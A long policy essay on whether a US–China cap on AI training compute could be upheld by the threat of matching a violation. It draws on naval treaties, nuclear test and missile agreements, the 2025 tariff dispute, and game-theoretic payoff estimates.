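Under New START, the temptation to cheat (T in the repeated game) was barely above the value of mutual restraint (C). If a secret batch of warheads were worth 2.55, compared with Gan's 3.2 for an AI breakout, and the other payoffs were the same, a state that would comply with a compute cap only if retaliation came within 34 months would comply with the warhead limit even if retaliation took more than eight years.

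The weak temptation to cheat also helps explain why the treaty did not break down before it expired. Both sides knew from 2021 that it would end on 5 February 2026, and backward induction predicts cheating well before a known end date. Yet neither side is known to have made a large increase in deployed warheads, presumably because loading warheads a few months early would have gained it nothing.

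This difference counts heavily against compute caps if a modest lead in AI could be decisive. Otherwise, violating a cap would be more like having a few extra warheads, and the parties could safely respond slowly or overlook small violations.

### Warheads do not improve themselves

An AI model trained above a cap might help its developers find better algorithms, whereas an extra warhead can't help build the next one. The violator's advantage could therefore grow while the other side was still checking the evidence. Better algorithms would also let developers do more under the same cap. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads allowed about the same destructive power in 2026 as in 2011. But if the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third of its level every year for 15 years, a fixed FLOP ceiling would allow the equivalent of 14 million times as much training as at the start. That pace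 may well not last so long, but negotiators would have to revise a compute cap often, and the agreement could fail at each revision.

New START lost American support partly because of weapons it did not count, even though nuclear weapons technology changes slowly. DiNanno called Russia's advantage in short-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". A cap on training runs would also leave out a lot, such as research on algorithms, which can change the balance much faster than a stock of short-range warheads can.

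### Parity made equal limits easy

The American and Russian arsenals were already close in size, so the same limit suited both countries. But the United States has far more chips than China, so it would have to give up far more under an equal cap.

Parity also made both countries' threats to build up credible under New START. The United States couldn't have frightened Russia with an overwhelming build-up, because Russia could have added almost as many warheads. With compute, the leading states can make a stronger threat than China can, so a cap would be less reciprocal in practice than the treaty was, at least until China had more chips.

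### Chips can respond faster than missiles

Loading more warheads onto submarines takes months, since each boat has to return to port in turn. Under a low cap, the leading states could match a forbidden training run much sooner, using chips already serving customers. Even Huawei's Horinger site could do a run at three times MIRI's ceiling in about ten hours. Preparing the run would take longer, but nobody would have to build anything. This faster response favours compute caps, provided the agreement leaves the chips in place.

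New START's verification is only partly a model for compute caps. Counting chips resembles counting launchers, because data centres are about as easy to find as missile silos. Counting training runs is more like counting the warheads inside a missile, which requires on-site inspection. After the inspections stopped, American intelligence could still rule out a large Russian excess of warheads but not a small one. That was good enough for warheads, but under a compute cap a single illicit training run could be the violation that matters, and satellites could miss it because it requires no new building.

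### Allies are a bigger gap for compute

Russia tolerated uncounted British and French weapons for as long as it took part in the treaty, and made them an issue only after relations had collapsed. The two arsenals are small next to its own. Under a compute cap, China would have much stronger grounds than Russia had for insisting that American allies count. By Epoch AI's estimates, countries other than the United States and China have together received more of the AI compute added since 2022 than China has. If an agreement left allied data centres uncounted, China could face more compute outside the limits than it had itself.

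## Did matching work under other arms limits and in trade?

The United States never matched Russia's possible excess under New START. But in several earlier arms control cases, and in the US-China trade dispute of 2025, one side broke or left a limit and the other responded. These cases show how quickly and how strongly governments respond, and whether both sides then return to restraint.

### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

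In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted total tonnages in the ratio 5:5:3. In return for its smaller share, Japan got limits on new fortifications in the Pacific, which made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, also limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

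Japan nearly refused the terms of the 1930 London Naval Treaty. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes how the navy's chief of staff, Katō Kanji, insisted on 70% of the American cruiser tonnage, while the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, argued that refusing to compromise could start an arms race that Japan could not win. A reciprocal cap relies on the same fear, which helped keep Japan in the treaty.

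A gunman shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi six weeks after he got the treaty approved, and he died months later. Katō's allies gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. It then demanded the same limits as the United States and Britain, and its delegates walked out of a new conference in January 1936 when they refused.

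The United States could still outbuild Japan in 1936, but the Japanese officials who worried most about this had lost power. Japan's navy also hoped that better ships would make up for smaller numbers. According to the naval history site NavWeaps, the navy minister told parliament in secret that, once the treaties ended, Japan could build ships suited to its own needs and would not need equal numbers. A state confident in its algorithms might likewise expect them to make up for a rival's larger stock of chips.

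The United States did build up its navy. Congress authorised another 1,325,000 tons of warships in the *Naval Expansion Act, 19 July 1940* (1940). Its cruisers, destroyers and submarines came to 740,000 tons, more than the 526,200 tons of such ships that the 1930 treaty had allowed the United States in total. Germany had just defeated France, so Congress was not responding only to Japan.

### A written right to match

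The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* also contains the closest precedent for a written right to match. France and Italy had stayed out of the new limits, and Britain worried about what they might build. Article 21, known as the escalator clause, therefore let a party exceed its limits if an outside power's new ships threatened its security. That party had to tell the others how much more it needed and why, and they could then make a "proportionate increase" in the same category of ship.

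In July 1936, Britain used the escalator clause of the 1930 London Naval Treaty, which let a country exceed its limits in response to shipbuilding outside the treaty and let the other parties make proportionate increases. Britain wanted to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its 150,000-ton limit because European countries outside the treaty had started or planned more than 70 submarines, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). The United States had the same destroyer limit and claimed the same 40,000 tons. Japan's limit was 105,500 tons, so its proportionate share was about 28,000 tons. Both countries had replied within about seven weeks, and the process didn't require anyone to allege cheating.

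Japan had only 11,059 tons of old destroyers to spare, so it proposed to keep 15,598 tons of old submarines as well (Timaru Herald, *Japan's Excess of Submarines*, 1936). That would put it 30% over its submarine limit, although Britain had claimed extra tonnage only in destroyers. The American ambassador in London passed on the British view that the old submarines were not very alarming (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*). The United States suggested that Japan invoke the clause separately for submarines. When Japan prepared to do so in December, American officials accepted that Japan was the "sole judge" of its own security needs (*Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*).

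This worked well as a procedure. The parties knew how much each could add, and they settled a dispute about categories without a crisis. But every change was an increase, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936, before anyone could find out whether the limits would come down again. The New Zealand Herald doubted that the American and Japanese decisions had much to do with Britain's, and thought the two countries were really arming against each other. On that view, a British worry about the Mediterranean had led to larger fleets in the Pacific. If a compute cap had a similar clause, a build-up by a third country could give the United States and China the same excuse to build up against each other.

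### Bigger guns and bigger battleships

The United States, Britain and France signed another treaty, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, in March 1936. It dropped the limits on total tonnage but restricted each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. It also provided for Japan's absence. The gun limit would rise automatically to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted 14 inches by 1 April 1937. A party could exceed the size limit if an outsider built a larger ship, but only after giving notice, consulting the others and waiting three months.

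Japan declined the gun limit on 27 March 1937, as the British foreign secretary told parliament (Hansard 1937). The higher limit then applied without any argument about evidence. This gave Britain and the United States the same right to match, but Britain could not use it for the ships it already had under way. Matthew Wright explains on the history site Navy General Board that Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, before Japan had answered. All five ships of its King George V class therefore had 14-inch guns. The United States was on a later schedule and gave its North Carolina class 16-inch guns.

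Battleship size was harder to settle because it depended on what Japan was secretly building. In January 1938 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported two battleships "of considerably greater tonnage than 35,000 tons". The three treaty powers asked Japan whether such reports were true, and Japan refused to say. In a telegram that March, the US secretary of state admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship (Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). The United States wanted to exceed the limit anyway. A few days later it proposed arguing that Japan's silence left the treaty powers no choice but to accept the reports (Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*).

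American motives were mixed, because the US Navy already wanted faster battleships, and its first sketches came to just over 49,000 tons. The United States at first refused any new upper limit. Britain wanted about 40,000 tons, partly because its home dockyards could not take much wider ships. On 30 June 1938, about three months after the formal notices, the three powers agreed on 45,000 tons. The minister in charge of the British navy told parliament that this was the lowest figure they could agree on, and that Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the present (Hansard (1938)).

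The reports from Tokyo were too low. Japan's Yamato and its sister ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. According to NavWeaps, Japan disguised the guns by naming them as a smaller type, and American naval intelligence still put the ships at 35,000 tons in October 1942. The treaty powers had therefore chosen a comparable response without knowing the true size of the ships and guns they were trying to match. The response was also slow, as the first of the 45,000-ton American ships entered service in 1943, more than a year after Yamato. This mattered little, because aircraft carriers did more than battleships to decide the Pacific war.

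Japan meanwhile presented itself as the injured side. *Navy Strength*, a newspaper report from April 1938, relays Japan's warning that it would have to build bigger ships if the treaty powers built ships over 35,000 tons, although Japan had already started building the battleship Yamato the previous November.

### The nuclear test moratorium

From November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban, with no treaty or inspectors in place. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless Western countries resumed, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. France, which was not part of the moratorium, tested its first bomb the next month, but the Soviet Union did not resume testing for another year and a half.

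The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, a day after announcing that it would. Over the next two months it tested dozens of weapons in the atmosphere, including the largest bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons. A programme of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been preparing it during the moratorium.

The United States tested a small device underground in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet test. It could respond this quickly because it had a test site available, but the site suited only low-yield tests. The United States did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing, according to Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Resumes Testing in Atmosphere with Medium-Sized Explosion*. President John F. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after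 a great deal of preparation".

In March 1962 Kennedy said the United States would not rely on another informal moratorium on nuclear testing. He argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for tests that might never take place. The leading states could have the same problem under a compute cap. They could store chips for years, but good researchers might not wait for permission to train a large model.

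Some restraint returned in August 1963, when the three countries signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The American tests may have helped by showing Moscow that it could not keep an advantage. But by then the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments, and radioactive fallout had alarmed the public. Leaving out underground tests also avoided a dispute over on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union feared would lead to spying, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

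### Keeping to SALT II without ratifying it

SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each superpower to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, with lower limits for particular types. The US Senate never approved it. Ronald Reagan attacked the treaty as a candidate, but in 1982, as president, he said the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. This was an informal reciprocal cap, much like Russia's promise after New START expired.

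Matching restraint under the SALT II treaty had some effect on American forces for a few years. In 1985 Reagan decided to dismantle an old missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over a limit. But the United States had been accusing the Soviet Union of violations since early 1984, mainly for testing a second new type of land-based missile, when the treaty allowed one, and for encoding data from missile tests. The Soviet Union said the missile was a permitted update of an older one.

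In May 1986 Reagan announced that the treaty would no longer determine American forces. The United States exceeded a limit that November, when it equipped one more bomber with cruise missiles. The increase was very small, came nearly three years after the United States first publicly accused the Soviet Union of violations, and had little to do with those alleged violations.

The Soviet Union said it would keep to the limits for the time being. The two countries then signed treaties banning medium-range missiles in 1987 and cutting long-range weapons in 1991, so one side's departure from a cap did not lead to an uncontrolled build-up. The American bomber probably contributed less to this outcome than the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations and a smaller military burden.

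### Five years over one Russian missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had violated the treaty by testing a cruise missile of this kind. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty too, including with missile-defence launchers in Europe that Russia said could fire banned missiles.

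According to American officials, Russia had deployed the missile by 2017. That December, the United States began research on a missile of its own, since the treaty allowed research but not testing or production. It hoped the prospect of facing such a missile would bring Russia back into compliance. When this failed, the United States gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a type of missile that the treaty had banned. It had accused Russia of violating the treaty five years earlier.

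The United States could wait because it already had similar missiles on ships and aircraft. A threat to match is also weak against a state that wants a weapon for use against someone else, and both countries had other rivals in mind. The United States left the treaty partly because of China, which was not a party and had built large numbers of medium-range missiles. American planners wanted to be able to deploy their own in Asia. Russia had neighbours with such missiles too, and had complained about this for years.

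The two sides have not returned to restraint. Russia offered not to deploy these missiles first, but NATO rejected the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed them. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by the offer, after the United States sent medium-range launchers to the Philippines and elsewhere.

### Matching each other's reductions

States can match cuts as well as increases. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, promised further cuts the following January. These pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, covered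 thousands of weapons and were made without a treaty or years of negotiation.

Both sides had reasons to give up these weapons anyway. Many had little military use once Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe, and both governments worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke apart. The initiatives included no inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of keeping weapons it had promised to remove. The initiatives are good evidence that one side's cut can prompt a quick response, but weaker evidence about whether a government would give up something it badly wanted.

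### Statistical studies of reciprocity

A few cases can't show how often great powers respond in kind. In *Three Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman looked for a general pattern in relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to the late 1980s. They used "events data", which are records of countries' actions towards one another, taken from news reports and scored as friendly or hostile.

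*Three-Way Street* draws on three such data sets and uses vector autoregression, which predicts each country's behaviour towards another from the recent behaviour of all of them. If Soviet hostility towards the United States regularly comes before American hostility towards the Soviet Union, even after allowing for how the United States was already behaving, this counts as reciprocity. The allowance matters because governments often repeat what they did last month. An earlier article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1991), criticised most previous studies for leaving out China, whose actions could affect both of the other countries.

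One study of three countries found that they reciprocated, and that relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". A later study using the same method, *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, examined 12 pairs of countries and found reciprocity in nearly every pair with a sustained conflict. So governments tend to respond in kind to both hostility and cooperation, which makes a threat to match a rival's actions more believable.

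But events data mostly record what governments said and did in diplomacy, and a speech is much easier to produce than a new weapon. The studies also measure responses to acts that happened, so they leave out hostile acts that a government decided against because it expected a response.

*Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), by George Downs and David Rocke, uses game theory and simulations to examine how states try to influence each other's arms programmes through their own. Its main concern is poor information. A state that misjudges its rival's forces may retaliate against an increase that never happened, and a false alarm under a compute cap would have the same effect. Spending figures don't show how often this happens, because two countries that build weapons for their own reasons can look much like two countries copying each other.

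### Tariffs, chips and rare earths

The United States and China have recently retaliated against each other, and some of their measures involved AI chips. In early 2025 the United States imposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl. The table shows the main steps after that, and its tariff rates exclude this 20%.

| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 April | Announces a 34% tariff | Announces 34% and requires export licences for seven rare earths |
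| 8–9 April | Raises its tariff to 84% | Raises its tariff to 84% |
| 9–11 April | Raises it to 125% and restricts Nvidia's H20 chip soon afterwards | Raises it to 125% and says it will ignore further increases |
| 12 May | Cuts its tariff to 10% under a truce agreed in Geneva | Does the same |
| May | Warns companies that using Huawei's AI chips may break US law, and halts sales of chip-design software | Approves few exports of rare earths |
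| June–July | Agrees a framework in London, then lifts the software restrictions and allows H20 sales | Agrees to speed up rare-earth licences |
| 29 September–10 October | Extends export restrictions to companies that blacklisted firms own, then threatens another 100% tariff | Greatly widens its rare-earth controls |
| 30 October | Halves the fentanyl tariff and suspends the new ownership rule for a year | Suspends its October controls for a year and promises to buy soybeans |

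Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed the last of these deals in Busan, South Korea.

In April, Washington and Beijing matched each other's tariffs exactly and within about two days, and the tariffs rose from 34% to 125% in a week. Washington treated China's responses as new offences and raised tariffs again, and Beijing then responded to the increase. A written limit on how far each side could go might have stopped the escalation sooner. The high tariffs lasted only about a month because they threatened to end most trade between the two countries, which neither government wanted.

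The two sides soon disputed what the Geneva truce covered, and each could believe that the other had cheated first. China had promised to suspend the non-tariff measures it had taken since 2 April. The United States thought this meant that rare earths would flow freely again, but China kept its licensing system and approved exports slowly. The day after the truce, the United States issued its warning about Huawei's chips, which China considered a breach. Trump said on 30 May that China had "totally violated" the agreement, and China accused the United States of the same a few days later.

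China retaliated most effectively by withholding rare-earth magnets, which the United States needed for cars, weapons and electronics, rather than by matching American measures. The shortage forced Ford to stop production at a Chicago factory for a week in May. When the United States let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to the deal on magnets. China had thus used American dependence on its magnets to loosen American controls on chips. This makes it more likely that China would punish an American violation of a compute cap, even if China had too few chips to gain from a race.

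The Busan truce has mostly held in 2026. It was due to expire on 10 November, but in September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had agreed to extend it to 10 January 2027 (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). He also said China was buying the promised 25 million tonnes of soybeans but not enough other farm products. In early November the United States was still pressing China to keep its promises on farm purchases and rare earths (Times of Oman, *US asks China to uphold Busan trade deal commitments*, 2026). On 9 November China formally extended its suspension of the wider rare-earth controls (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

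The truce has survived for more than a year because neither side has treated unmet promises as a reason to end it. That tolerance would be useful under a compute cap. But the truce leaves China's original rare-earth licences and many American chip controls in place, and a two-month extension gives neither government much reason to plan for long-term cooperation.

### When restraint came back

The cases differ most in how long the response took. Response times in the table start from the first public violation or accusation, except for battleships, where they start from the attaché's report.

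| Case | Time to a response | Size of the response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyers, 1936 | 7 weeks | Proportionate | The treaty expired |
| Battleship size, 1938 | 5 months for a new limit, 5 years for a ship | Smaller than the Japanese excess | A naval race |
| Nuclear tests, 1961 | 2 weeks underground, 8 months in the atmosphere | Smaller at first | A partial ban after 2 years |
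| SALT II, 1986 | Nearly 3 years | One bomber over a limit | New treaties in 1987 and 1991 |
| INF Treaty, 2019 | 5 years | Tests, then deployments | No new agreement |
| Tariffs, April 2025 | About 2 days | Equal | A truce after a month |

Governments responded quickly when they could use something they already had, such as old destroyers, a tunnel in Nevada or the power to set tariffs, but took years when they had to design and build a weapon. Matching a forbidden training run with existing chips would be one of the faster responses.

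Matching alone did not clearly restore any of the arms limits. Where restraint returned, the two sides had negotiated a new agreement, usually after a crisis or a change of leader. Retaliation in trade brought a settlement much sooner, probably because it hurt both countries' companies and consumers almost at once. A compute race would be more like an arms race in this respect, because the companies training the models would profit early, while the greatest danger would come later, if at all.

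In several cases the injured side also wanted to exceed the limit for its own reasons. The US Navy wanted faster battleships in 1938, and American planners wanted medium-range missiles for Asia in 2019. A violation gave them a justification, and afterwards they had little interest in returning to the limit.

These cases make matching look worse than it is because they mostly begin with a violation or a departure. If the fear of a response stopped nine out of ten governments that were tempted to cheat, a list of violations would include only the tenth. A decision not to build a missile or an oversized ship leaves historians much less evidence than a missile test or the ship itself. Hamaguchi's argument in 1930 is a rare recorded example, and the prime minister also had other reasons for wanting a treaty. The threat of matching may also explain why neither country tested during the 34 months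 of the test moratorium, or both may have had little need to test. Without more evidence of what leaders considered and rejected, the number of failures can't show how often the threat works.

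## Would Washington and Beijing accept a common ceiling?

The threat of matching works only between governments that have already accepted a cap. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk regularly about AI, but not to limit compute. Both have reasons to want a common ceiling, but each would dislike most of the terms that would attract the other.

### What the United States would give up

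Americans who worry about AI safety can still oppose a common ceiling. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, expects transformative AI by 2028 and supports safety talks with China. But it argues that the United States should first extend its lead by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. According to the paper, these steps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would give the United States more influence over Chinese safety practices and put companies in both countries under less pressure to skip safety checks than in a close race.

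A long American lead would also make a treaty less necessary. If Chinese developers were two years behind, American developers could probably pause for several months without an agreement and still be ahead.

But that lead is not assured. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, yet Anthropic describes the present lead only as "at least several months" and blames smuggling and other loopholes for its not being larger. The company has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in September.

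Forethought worries more about what happens if a deal fails. Because Plan A would shrink the American lead, China would be better placed to win a later race than without a deal. Even if the two sides destroyed each other's data centres, China would keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought fears that a Chinese victory would end in a single global dictatorship. It still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of such a dictatorship, but it would prefer a version that kept the present balance of power.

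Gan's payoffs give a rough idea of how much this matters. If control in a race follows compute, the United States gets 1.98 from racing with ten times China's compute, and 2.5 from a cap that shares control equally. If the cap collapsed after the American advantage had shrunk to 1.75 to 1, as it would by 2040 under Plan A, the United States would get only 1.33. It should therefore join only if the chance of collapse is below

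(2.5 − 1.98) / (2.5 − 1.33), or about 44%.

According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project itself estimates a 48% chance that Plan A would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. On these numbers, the United States would narrowly refuse. The calculation slightly undervalues the deal, because it ignores the years of restraint before a collapse and treats an impaired agreement as a collapsed one. The terms matter more than the exact probability. If the agreement kept the ratio of chips at 10 to 1, a collapse would put the United States back where it started, so it would lose little by trying.

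### What is left to offer China

The United States could once have offered chips in return for Chinese restraint. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes how little that offer now achieves. Around the time of the Beijing summit in May, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. But Washington would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese concerns about tampering and backdoors. Fudan's researchers conclude that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on a supply it considers insecure.

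Six months later Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was trying to develop its own chips and was probably many years behind. A government that holds back from buying the chips when it can is unlikely to obey a cap to keep access to them.

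The United States can offer to stop its companies from training larger models, which China can't do itself however many chips Huawei makes. Washington could also offer lower tariffs or access to chipmaking machines, but these wouldn't ease any Chinese fear that American AI will soon be far stronger. If no embargo can stop China's programme, restraint may be the most valuable thing Washington has left to offer.

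### How a ceiling looks from Beijing

An equal ceiling would suit China because it would halt a race that China may be losing and would treat China as a peer. Being treated as a peer seems to matter a good deal to China. Fudan's researchers interpret Bessent's remarks in May as the first public American acknowledgement that China can compete on an equal footing. That is a generous reading, since Bessent also called the Chinese "substantially behind us" and said the two countries could talk because "we are in the lead".

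A ratio would be harder to accept. On Gan's numbers, a cap that gave China one chip for every ten American ones, and a proportional share of control, would still be worth about 1.0 to China, while a race at those odds would be worth almost nothing. But this assumes that the odds stay the same. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up in the 2030s, a ratio signed now, or a freeze at present levels, would prevent them from doing so. Friedman concludes that a deal preserving a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment", while Washington is most likely to reject the concessions that would win China over.

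Beijing can easily see a proposed slowdown as an American bid for dominance, as its response to an American proposal in September shows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down and that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. The essay also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

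Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was milder, warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for the open development of AI for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put Beijing's question more directly in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), asking what cooperation would look like if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's compute.

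These were responses to a plan that combined a slowdown with an embargo, so they are weak evidence about an equal ceiling. More recent remarks by two senior Chinese experts are more relevant. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes a forum in Hong Kong where both rejected slowing AI in general. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and would restrict only systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. Neither makes policy, but their remarks suggest that a compute cap would have few ready supporters in Beijing.

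Chinese leaders might also understand the dangers of AI and still refuse a common ceiling. Friedman criticises Plan A for assuming that the Communist Party will change its mind once it understands the stakes. The Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security, so it might prefer weaker AI under its own control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect. It also prefers larger forums. Xi has urged the United Nations to lead on AI regulation, and Semafor notes that Beijing is hurrying to set up a global AI cooperation organisation. A treaty written mainly by Washington and Beijing would fit poorly with that policy.

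### China's refusal of nuclear limits

China has already faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. Since 2019, the United States has asked it to join arms control talks with Russia, and China has always declined. When Trump raised the idea again in August 2025, Guo called it "neither reasonable nor realistic" because the Chinese and American arsenals were not on the same level. That year, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the US military stockpile and about 4,300 in Russia's. China says the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first.

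China might still accept some common limits. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would be happy to join "the next day" if the United States came down to China's level. Fu was sure that this would not happen, so he risked nothing by making the offer, but it is consistent with the rest of China's policy. A low ceiling on training runs, such as MIRI's, would come close to meeting his condition, because American companies would have to give up more than Chinese ones.

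The same history also gives a reason to doubt that Beijing would accept a common ceiling. China showed no interest in accepting New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, even though that was more than twice the size of its whole arsenal. One likely reason is that it planned to build more. Another is that a small arsenal relies heavily on secrecy, since an enemy that knew where every missile was could try to destroy them all in one attack.

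China might also be uncomfortable with inspections of its data centres, because they would show how few advanced chips it has, which of them were smuggled in, and how much Huawei still depends on foreign parts. The leading states could use this information to tighten their export controls. China might therefore agree to an equal cap but reject the inspectors needed to check it.

### Does China need a deal?

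Plan A assumes that China will want an agreement because it will otherwise fall hopelessly behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the LessWrong essay that criticised Plan A's lack of procedures, doubts this too. It puts the American lead at about eight months and leaves open whether that lead will grow, whether AI will improve so fast that eight months would bring dominance, and whether Beijing would recognise the danger if it did. China would have to accept all of this before it saw an invasive treaty as necessary.

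Meanwhile, China leads in much of what an AI economy would need. The essay's examples include batteries, electricity, power plants, industrial and humanoid robots, rare earths and older kinds of semiconductor. It argues that a rising and confident country is unlikely to decide within a few years that only one of the most invasive agreements in history can save it.

Kokotajlo conceded that Plan A's argument for why China would sign becomes much weaker if China catches up, or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The essayist accepted his reply that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind generally wants one more than the leader does.

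Kokotajlo's rule is right but incomplete. Both sides have to want an agreement at the same time, and each has to know that it is falling behind. American officials say that China is far behind, and Chinese leaders may believe that they are catching up. If both sides are confident, neither will feel the need for a deal, even if an outsider can see that it would help at least one of them.

### The two sides want a cap at different times

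As its lead shrinks, the leader gains more from a common ceiling and the rival gains less. The table shows this using Gan's payoffs, assuming that control follows compute in a race and is shared equally under the cap. Each figure is what a government gains by joining the cap instead of racing. The columns marked "no risk" are for a government that sees no danger of catastrophe.

| US compute relative to China's | US gain, Gan's risks | US gain, no risk | China's gain, Gan's risks | China's gain, no risk |
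|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.75 to 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Parity | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

If neither government fears a catastrophe, both gain from a common ceiling only while neither has more than about 1.9 times as much compute as the other. The United States has seven to nine times China's compute, so it would refuse. By the time the United States wanted a deal, China might be about to overtake it and want to wait.

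A common ceiling is harder to agree on if each government expects to end up ahead. Suppose Washington expects to keep a tenfold advantage in compute, while Beijing expects to end up with twice as much as the United States. They can't both be right, but both would refuse the ceiling if neither feared a catastrophe.

Fear of AI itself changes the result much more than the balance of compute does. With Gan's risks, both governments gain from a cap in every row of the table, because a race endangers even the winner. This suggests that the prospects for a cap depend less on the ratio of chips than on whether both governments come to think a race could destroy them. A serious accident or better evidence about how advanced models behave might persuade them.

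Equal caps are easiest for both countries to accept when they have similar amounts of compute, which is also when the threat to match a violation deters least. An agreement would be easier to enforce if it were reached early, while the American lead is still large, but the United States would then probably insist on terms that China would call containment.

### What the two governments have agreed

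American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the planned second round never took place. The talks resumed in 2026.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | How to check this |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To restart government talks on AI | The agenda |
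| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in major military decisions that involve AI | How this would work |

The September agreement is the most concrete, but the two official texts give the dialogue different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The difference may be trivial, but a compute treaty would require the two governments to agree on far more exact definitions.

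CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could help under a later cap by letting a government explain a suspicious training run before its rival responded.

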